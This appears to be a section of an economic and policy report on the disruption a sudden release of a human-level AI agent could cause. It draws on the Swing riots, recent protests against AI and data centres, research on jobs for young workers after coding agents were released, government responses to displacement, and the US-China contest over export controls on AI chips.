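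The first riots broke out in east Kent in August 1830, after poor harvests and a very wet spring and summer. According to *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something after Swing*, a study of how the movement died out, the protests spread beyond east Kent only after the first trial ended in sentences that the Home Secretary, Robert Peel, called lenient. Labourers burned barns, drove out the officials who ran poor relief, demanded higher wages and sent threatening letters signed by Captain Swing. They attacked 514 threshing machines before the end of the year. Estimates of the overall scale vary widely. Caprettini and Voth count more than 3,000 incidents in all, while Bristol Radical History Group's *Tolpuddle and Swing* gives a deliberately conservative count of around 350 fires and 350 riots.

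The people closest to the labourers often gave way. Many farmers agreed to a minimum wage, and in one part of Wiltshire those who still had machines set them out for the crowd to break. Magistrates in many places advised farmers to stop using the machines, until Peel's successor, Lord Melbourne, reminded the magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property. The national government reacted slowly, then sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Hobsbawm and George Rudé's *Captain Swing* (1969) records that the authorities carried out 19 of the death sentences and transported 481 people to Australia. Most of the rioting was over by April 1831, partly because spring work had returned.

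The wage increases soon disappeared. Some economists think fear of further riots helped to pass the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to more of the middle class but not to farm labourers. An official inquiry blamed the riots largely on the system of poor relief, and in 1834 Parliament made relief harder to get.

### How much the machines mattered

Historians have also blamed the Swing riots on hunger, Irish migrants and the loss of common land. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues wrote in 2015 that others had greatly exaggerated the role of fear of machines, both in these riots and among the Luddites. Caprettini and Voth set out to measure that role.

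"Rage Against the Machines" compares the locations of threshing machines with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. It locates the machines from agricultural surveys and from 549 advertisements in 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, most of them for farms for sale or to let that had a machine. Riots occurred in 13.6 percent of the parishes where it found no machine and in 26.1 percent of those where it found at least one. After adjustment for population, the share of farm workers, distance from the first riot and other differences, each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

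This does not prove that the machines caused the riots. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, or something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for a reason to own a machine that had nothing to do with the mood of the labourers, and they found it in the soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. The calculation then goes as follows:

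1. A parish entirely on clay had 0.034 fewer machines than a similar parish with no clay.
2. It also had 0.218 fewer riots.
3. If clay affected riots only through machines, then 0.034 machines account for 0.218 riots, which is about 6.4 riots per machine.

This figure is more than sixteen times the simple estimate, and it probably overstates the effect of each real machine. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement for one. If newspaper advertisements covered about one machine in nine everywhere, each machine in the data represents nine real ones, and the effect per real machine falls to about 0.7 riots. That would still be more than twice the number of riots in an average parish.

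Step 3 could also be wrong. Wheat farms needed many hands at harvest and few in winter, so wheat parishes might have been more restless even without machines. Clay had no connection with unrest before 1830 or with how much a parish spent on the poor, which is reassuring. But 1830 was an unusually bad year, so the earlier years don't settle the matter. In their working paper *Rage Against the Machines* (2017, revised 2019), Voth and Caprettini calculated that clay's direct effect on riots would have to make up about three quarters of the total before their result lost statistical significance. The claim that machines caused riots is fairly convincing, but the estimate of the effect's exact size is not.

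The link between machines and riots was much weaker where labourers could find other work. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the closer half, the link was only a third as strong as in the farther half, probably because a labourer who lost his winter income could leave for a town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which labourers used to keep a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth (2018) reported in a policy brief, *Rage against the machines*, that it was weaker where parishes gave more generous poor relief. They describe these simple correlations as suggestive. The heavily enclosed Midlands were an exception to the finding on enclosure. They stayed almost entirely quiet, perhaps because industry there was growing.

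Voth does not think machines fully explain the riots. In an interview with the American Economic Association, he compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that somebody will always throw a match, so one has to ask why the forest was dry.

### Whether the unrest reversed anything

Hobsbawm thought the farm labourers were the most successful of the machine-breakers, though they seemed the most helpless. Threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. Caprettini and Voth's working paper supports him. Between 1832 and 1853, a parish about 32 kilometres from the machine-breaking, the average distance, adopted 42 percent more threshing and mowing machines than a parish where it had happened. It also had a third more inventors with patents in the decade after the riots. These results deserve less weight than the rest, because Caprettini and Voth left them out of the main text of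 their 2020 article.

Farmers may have had reasons besides fear for giving up their machines. They helped to pay for poor relief, so a machine that put labourers out of work could raise the amount its owner paid. Many had never much liked the machines, and Hobsbawm admitted that he could not separate the effect of this reluctance from that of the riots. Giving up a machine also carried little commercial risk, because the neighbours were giving theirs up too and tariffs kept out most foreign grain. An AI company that withdrew an agent would have no such protection from competitors.

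The reversal was partial. Employers withdrew the machines and the labourers stopped rioting, but wages stayed low and hundreds of people had been transported to Australia. Later in the century, steam-driven machines took over threshing. The delay still helped, because a labourer who was forty in 1830 could keep threshing by hand for much of his remaining working life, while his children had time to find other work. Delay can help workers nearly as much as reversal, but this is much less true in a race between states.

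### Robots and elections

Workers in rich democracies can now also fight back by voting. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent. Other researchers then studied how people in the affected places voted.

Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared local labour markets in the United States in *Political Machinery* (2018). They estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry had installed. Support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in the more exposed areas, even after they accounted for competition from imports. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not risen in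 the years just before the election. But Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so almost any modest influence could have decided the result.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 and found that people with greater exposure to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties. They estimated exposure from the jobs each person would probably have held before robots were introduced, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was installing robots. They didn't rely on people's current jobs because a worker displaced by a robot may now be doing something else.

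Votes of this kind seldom get robots removed. Many angry voters support parties that blame immigrants or foreign trade, so job losses at home could make a government more hostile to other countries even if nobody riots.

### Opposition to AI in 2025 and 2026

Many people disliked AI before it had done much measurable damage to employment. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. These figures don't show why people were concerned, but protesters have expressed several distinct grievances.

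The largest campaigns oppose data centres, mostly over power, water and land. The Los Angeles Times' *Man speaking against data center arrested at Imperial County board meeting* (2026) describes American council meetings where police dragged residents out and people threatened officials. Voters in one Missouri city voted out every council member who had supported a data centre, and some developers elsewhere have paused or abandoned projects.

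Protesters broke into the building site of a Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam on 6 November 2026, climbed a crane and set off flares, according to NDTV's *Protesters Climb Crane, Set Off Flares At Microsoft Data Centre Site* (2026). Police later arrested between 150 and 200 people. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* reports that protesters damaged the site and that the coalition behind the campaign complained about gas prices and an overloaded grid that was delaying new homes. According to CNews' *Арестованы почти 200 человек, в знак протеста прорвавшихся на площадку ЦОДа Microsoft* (2026), the coalition wants governments to pause large new sites until they have stricter rules, but is not asking them to close existing ones.

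Other activists had earlier attacked the same site, throwing balloons filled with a corrosive mixture over the fence to eat away the foundations. The developer said the concrete was undamaged and the work on schedule. 24 Канал's *Напад на центр обробки даних Microsoft* reports that the group, Extinction Rebellion, objected to lost jobs, the use of artists' work without consent and Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli army, as well as the site's electricity use.

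Strikes have been about jobs and creative work, and they have produced the clearest concessions. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in scripts after a 2023 strike. In July 2025, American video-game performers ended a strike of almost a year with a contract that requires companies to get their consent before making digital copies of them. Neither group tried to get rid of the technology. Hobsbawm described a similar approach among British unions in the nineteenth century, when they stopped trying to keep machines out and instead sought to bring them under union pay and conditions.

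The most serious violence had a different alleged motive. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters, according to the authorities' account in KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with* (2026). Nobody was hurt. He was carrying a document about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction". He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Groups that campaign against dangerous AI, including PauseAI, condemned the attack, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged with*. One man's alleged crime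 is weak evidence of how a million unemployed people would behave.

| Grievance | Usual demand | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Limits on replacing people | Similar work elsewhere, or income people can rely on |
| Electricity, water and land | Stop or move a data centre | A refused permit, or a builder who pays for new power supply |
| Art and voices | Consent and payment | A contract or licence |
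| Safety | Slow or stop the most capable systems | A halt that also covers competitors |

A town council can settle a complaint about electricity on its own, but no single company or country can fully meet the demand about safety. A sudden release could lead all four groups to protest in the streets together, and a concession to one might do nothing for the others.

### When job loss becomes unrest

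Most new machines have caused no revolt. Caprettini and Voth call unrest over technological unemployment rare. Printers mostly accepted power presses after 1815, and miners accepted blasting because it didn't change the coal-cutter's position. In the twentieth century, American telephone companies replaced their operators with automatic switching, city by city, and there was no uprising, although operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young women. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) that many displaced operators ended up in worse-paid work or none, while younger women found other jobs.

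Threshing differed from telephone work in that it was the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties, the machines created no new skilled jobs, and many labourers lived far from any growing town. The rioters could also reach the machines, and much of the local population was on their side. Timing mattered too. Hobsbawm noted that employers usually brought in machines during good years, when displaced workers could find other work. By the next slump, new workers were already running the machines, and the old ones had lost their bargaining power.

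A human-level agent released suddenly would displace workers quickly, as threshing machines did. It might be worse for office workers in one respect, because the jobs they would normally move to are also done at a computer. Physical work would remain, but a fifty-year-old accountant can't easily become an electrician, and wages would fall if many people tried. But rich countries have far better income support than an English parish did in 1830, and a release during a boom would give people more time to adjust.

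The accountant also couldn't break the machine that replaced her. Her employer's agent may run in a data centre on another continent, and if protesters shut that one down, the company can use another. Angry workers would therefore have more reason to pressure politicians, who may respond with the reckless policies that Leicht fears. Income support and public jobs would do more good if governments prepared them before a release. In the 1830s Parliament examined poor relief only after the riots, and then made it harsher.

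## Jobs, firms and markets after capable agents were released, 2025–2026

AI companies released coding agents widely in 2025 and stronger ones through 2026. These agents do part of what a human-level agent would do, so the labour market of those two years is the best evidence of how much economic disruption a release causes by itself. Overall, these releases have caused little disruption so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no sign of widespread job displacement in American payroll records up to June 2026. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen, and economists disagree about how much of that fall AI explains.

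### From a release to a lost job

Several things have to happen before a release costs anyone a job:

1. A firm buys the agent, and its staff start to use it.
2. The firm reorganises its work, including how people check what the agent produces.
3. Output per employee rises.
4. Customers buy too little of the extra output to keep all the staff busy.
5. The firm dismisses people, or stops replacing those who leave.

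Many firms have not adopted AI. In September 2023, only 3.7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used it, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The Bureau changed its question in November 2025, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), so later figures aren't comparable with that one. The share answering yes to the new question rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, though a firm that answers yes may use AI for very little.

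Reorganising takes time even where money is no obstacle. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year, with no limit on spending on AI tools. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests. Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level, but only in the tenth month.

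Some of that rise would have happened anyway. When He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier months, and with coworkers whose AI use had not changed, their main estimate was a gain of 46 percent. About 12 points of that came when a developer first used the tools, and the rest built up with practice. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two stricter methods put the average gain at 14 to 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant.

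The company then ran short of reviewers. Pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not fall, though this measure would miss many kinds of defect.

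### More code, but little more software in use

The gains shrink again between writing code and releasing software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, including agents that work unattended, saved 180 percent more sets of code changes than their matches, but worked on 50 percent more projects and released 30 percent more software.

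New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Quartz (2026) pointed out that delay may explain part of this gap, because code written today may take months to reach customers. Demirer and colleagues also left out software that companies write for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by weak links. If a product needs both an AI tool's work and a person's, speeding up the tool soon leaves the person as the limit. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows how strong the limit is. If A is the AI tool's output and H is human effort, and both start at 1, final output is:

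Y = (0.5A⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling A raises final output by 21 percent. Multiplying A by ten raises it by 26 percent, and further increases have no noticeable effect. Doubling both A and H would double final output.

Whether higher output per worker reduces employment depends on demand. Suppose each employee of a firm can produce 30 percent more. If sales also rise by 30 percent, the firm still needs all its staff. If sales rise by only 10 percent, it needs 1.10 ÷ 1.30, or about 85 percent, of them. A firm that loses 15 percent of its staff each year to retirement and other jobs can reach that level in a year by not hiring, without dismissing anyone.

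### Workers aged 22 to 25

The payroll data fit that last calculation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that were in the data throughout. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent.

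Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do a task rather than help them with it. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found a similar decline in government records. In the most exposed combinations of industry and state, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

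Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. In a separate comparison, young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the difference falls to 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. This could mean that something other than AI hurt graduates, or that AI is best at the kind of written knowledge that degrees teach.

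Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the relative decline in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home. When Lambert and Schindler estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing supports their finding. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

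Other research also points to remote work. Federal Reserve economists calculated that it could explain as much as 64 percent of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). Joshua Mask (2026), an economist at Temple University, found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. A plausible reason is that beginners learn less when experienced colleagues aren't in the room, so firms prefer people who already know the job.

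This does not rule out AI as a cause. In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work only reduces the 18-point difference to 15 points. The shortfall also kept growing into 2026, which a one-time move to remote work could explain only if its effect grew each year. The two causes may also work together. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine could then take over.

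Unemployment figures show less than employment figures do. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that a September 2026 working paper by Robert Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is not unemployed, so this result and the payroll result can both be true. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, although they are much less likely to work in exposed occupations.

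Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Rost and Stephany cite an October 2026 International Monetary Fund study of 110 economies. In that study, job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones. German researchers who accounted for remote work and the recession found no statistically significant effect on workers in their twenties.

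In a study of more than 21,000 American firms, those that spent the most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 percent over the two years after adoption, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). This doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because a growing firm can afford both AI and new staff.

Rost and Stephany surveyed 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. On average, managers expected AI to reduce hiring of both beginners and experienced people over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners. Among firms whose revenue was falling and that expected further declines, 42 percent expected to hire fewer beginners because of AI, compared with 28.5 percent among most other firms. A sudden release would therefore probably eliminate more jobs in a recession. But these are forecasts, and managers with falling sales may blame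 AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Most likely, AI has reduced junior hiring in some occupations by less than 19 percent, and remote work and a weak market for graduates account for much of the rest of the decline.

### Share prices

Investors react much faster than employers because they trade on forecasts. On 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 percent. The company lost nearly $600 billion of market value because investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips. By late June the shares had closed at a record high.

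Cowork, Anthropic's agent for people who don't program, set off a similar scare in February 2026, just after the company added plug-ins for legal and other office work. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell information to lawyers and other professionals, each fell more than 10 percent. Bloomberg and Reuters both linked the fall to the plug-ins. The plug-ins were only days old, so the three companies could not have lost many customers to them.

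A fall in share prices can reverse completely once investors change their minds, as Nvidia's did. It can still do lasting damage if a company responds by cutting staff or a government takes it as proof that a rival has pulled ahead.

### How long the harm lasts

People recover from job loss much more slowly. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms. Their long-term losses averaged 25 percent of earnings a year. They found new jobs, but their skills and seniority were worth less to the new employer.

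Laid-off workers lose much more in earnings when the economy is weak. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), estimated how much American men lost in earnings over the twenty years after a mass layoff. The loss equaled 1.4 years of their previous earnings if unemployment was below 6 percent when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

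Whole districts can stay poor after the economic shock that hurt them stops growing. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the American local labour markets most exposed to Chinese imports still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019, although the surge in imports had levelled off around 2010. Few of the people who lost factory work moved into other jobs nearby, so about 86 percent of the lost factory employment appeared as a lower overall employment rate. The comparison with AI is imperfect because imports stayed high after 2010, so the study shows what happens when a shock stops growing, rather than when it is removed.

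Total employment can also recover when the workers who lost their jobs do not. *Places versus People* (2025), by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two other economists, followed individual workers. After 2010 the number of jobs in the exposed places more than fully recovered, mostly because young people and immigrants took jobs in services such as health care and retail. The former factory workers mostly stayed where they were, and their earnings did not fully recover. A government that waits for total employment to recover may therefore find that different people hold the new jobs. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* covers a related problem, that job losses at existing firms show up before new firms have created jobs.

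The young people missing from the 2026 payrolls have better prospects than a fifty-year-old factory worker. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first, and that the gap halved within five years and vanished within ten. But junior jobs eventually came back for those graduates. If AI permanently removes the tasks beginners learn from, waiting won't help as much, and firms may later run short of the experienced people they still want.

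### What governments can do within months

The main options differ in speed and in whom they help:

| Response | How soon it can start | Whom it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | Weeks, if the state can already pay people | Anyone short of income |
| Short-time work, in which the state tops up pay for reduced hours | Weeks where a scheme exists | People who still have a job |
| Limits on dismissal | Days or weeks, by decree | People who still have a job |
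| Wage insurance, which pays part of the gap between an old wage and a lower new one | Months, if the state must build it | People who lose a job and find a worse one |

Governments can replace lost income quickly, but payments do not replace a lost career. In 2020, during the pandemic, the United States began sending payments to households within three weeks of passing the law that authorized them.

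Short-time work subsidies suit temporary shocks. *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais, 2023) found that the Italian scheme saved many jobs during the financial crisis, but when the shock lasted, the scheme kept people in weak firms and made it harder for stronger firms to recruit. If an agent has permanently taken over the work, the subsidy only postpones the job loss, though a delay can still help, as it did for farm labourers after the Swing riots.

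The fastest response is to limit dismissals, as Italy did in March 2020 when it banned most dismissals for economic reasons. Such limits may also discourage hiring. Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab (2006) estimated that one American legal doctrine against unfair dismissal reduced employment by 0.8 to 1.7 percent in the states whose courts adopted it. A ban would do almost nothing for the young people in the payroll data, because firms never hired them. A temporary subsidy for hiring and training beginners would address that problem better.

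The evidence on wage insurance is encouraging. When workers aged 50 and over lost jobs to foreign trade and took lower-paid ones, an American programme paid them up to half the difference in wages for two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared workers just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the extra taxes and savings on benefits roughly covered the programme's cost. Congress let the programme lapse for newly displaced workers in 2022.

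To get wage insurance for trade-related job losses, workers had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. An AI version should not require such proof, since economists with millions of payroll records still can't agree on which jobs were lost to AI. Because wage insurance tops up the pay of people who take worse-paid jobs, it would fail if no such jobs were available, which could happen after the release of a true human-level agent.

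### Whether a human-level agent would remove the bottlenecks

Most delays so far occur at steps that still need a person. A human-level agent could review code, test it, write the manual and answer customers' complaints. In the weak-link formula, doubling the speed of the AI tool alone raised output by 21 percent, but output would double if an agent also did the human step twice as fast. The software company moved much of its reviewing to AI tools within ten months. The German managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone when the work needed judgement, and an agent with good judgement would weaken that objection.

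This also makes stable employment in 2026 a poor guide to the effects of later releases. As long as a person does the slowest step in a process, that person becomes more valuable as the other steps speed up. Once an agent can do that step too, the firm may need nobody in the process. Employment could therefore hold up through several releases and then drop after one that is only slightly better.

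Other bottlenecks would remain because they don't depend on the agent's abilities. Customers would have no extra time to use new apps, and they take time to trust a new supplier. At the software company, output rose 44 percent in code begun since 2022 but only about 12 percent in older code, and most large firms run on old systems. Running agents also costs money. The company's monthly spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and the cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold. If millions of firms wanted agents on the same day, there would not be enough chips to run them all.

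A human-level agent would probably remove the bottlenecks inside firms that work mainly with text and code, while customers, old systems and a shortage of chips would slow everything else. At those firms, large job losses could follow a release within months instead of years. A retraining programme started on the day of the release would then be too late for many people.

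## The United States, China and advanced chips, 2022–2026

The contest over advanced chips is the closest existing thing to an AI arms race. Training and running capable AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the best ones come mostly from the American company Nvidia, which has them made in Taiwan. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to keep these chips from China. China has responded by restricting minerals that American industry needs. By December 2026 the two governments had suspended several measures but repealed very few, and each was spending heavily to depend less on the other.

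### The first chip rules and China's replies

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for exporting the most advanced AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China. It would refuse most applications. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, which announced an extension of the controls a year later, gave China's military modernisation as the reason for them.

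The first rule caught only chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed a chip for China, the H800, that computed as fast as its best chip, the H100, but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Bureau closed this loophole with a limit based on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H800 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, above the main limit of 4,800.

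China responded faster each time. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and in July 2023 it announced licence requirements for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military equipment. It announced similar requirements for graphite three days after the American extension of October 2023. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted more chipmaking equipment. Its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) described the aim as impairing China's ability to make chips for advanced weapons and AI. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. China cited national security, but most observers saw the ban as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export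 of critical minerals* (2026).

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for close allies. It also covered the weights of some AI models.

### DeepSeek's R1

A few days later, on 20 January, DeepSeek released R1. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, four months after OpenAI first released a version of o1. DeepSeek reported training the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 H800s for 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if all the chips ran together. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

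Critics of the controls concluded that a shortage of chips had led Chinese engineers to find ways to use fewer of them. Defenders answered that DeepSeek had used chips that were legal until October 2023, so R1 revealed a gap in the first rule and came too early to test the second. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that cheaper training would only lead companies to train bigger models, so chips would matter as much as before. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. The defenders have the stronger argument, though the lead protected by the controls was only four months.

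R1 led Washington to tighten the controls. President Trump called the model a wake-up call, and within days his officials were discussing limits on the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limit. They required licences for the chip in April 2025, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, but Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and most of the customers did not come back.

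### The trade conflict of 2025 and the Busan truce

Trump announced tariffs on most of the world's countries on 2 April 2025. Two days later China matched the new 34 percent tariff on its goods and required export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and missiles. By mid-April the United States was charging 145 percent on most Chinese goods and China 125 percent on American ones. In May the two governments cut these rates to 30 and 10 percent for 90 days.

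The truce almost failed because the United States thought China was releasing rare earths too slowly. In late May the United States began to require licences for exports of chip-design software to China. In June China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports, and in early July the United States withdrew the software restriction entirely. This was the most complete reversal of the contest. It probably helped that the restriction lasted only about five weeks, because Chinese companies had no time to replace the software.

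On 29 September the Bureau issued its affiliates rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they held at least a half share. The stated aim was to stop those companies from using subsidiaries to avoid the restrictions. On 9 October China, again citing national security, announced wider rare-earth controls that would have covered even some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff.

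Donald Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mostly by suspending measures. The United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended the affiliates rule for a year, to 9 November 2026 unless extended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). China suspended its October export controls and its 2024 ban on mineral exports to the United States. China's rare-earth licences of April 2025 and the main American chip rules stayed in force. The agreement therefore restored roughly the conditions of summer 2025, which were still far from those of 2022.

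### Licensed sales that hardly moved

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The Bureau would now consider each application for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory below a set speed, rather than presume refusal. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's next generation of chips, with a TPP of about 36,000, stayed off limits.

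The conditions capped a chip's sales to China at half of its sales in the United States, barred sales that would delay any American order, and required an independent American laboratory to test the shipments. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that the chips had to pass through the United States and were subject to a 25 percent tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for months that keeping American chips out of China only helped Chinese competitors.

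The next obstacle was the Chinese government. In July, more buyers had US licences but deliveries were still negligible, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. By August, China was issuing its own import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had American permission for perhaps 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

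By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Washington had approved ten buyers, and even if each had received 10,000, their total would have been only a sixth of the number in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. It gave no reason, but Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

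The United States relaxed a control, and China responded by restricting its own companies, which wanted the chips. In Osgood's terms, this was a concession that China did not reciprocate, although the tariff and the sales cap made it look more like a business arrangement.

### The American rules of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent them in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to stop this. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

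Since 19 November, anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world has needed a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s or H200s. A company just under the limit would need five months for a training run that DeepSeek completed in about two months with 2,048 chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to the combined total for data centres that work together as one, but a company could apparently still rent smaller amounts from unconnected centres.

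Chips already installed abroad can require a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems used by online shops and social media are exempt.

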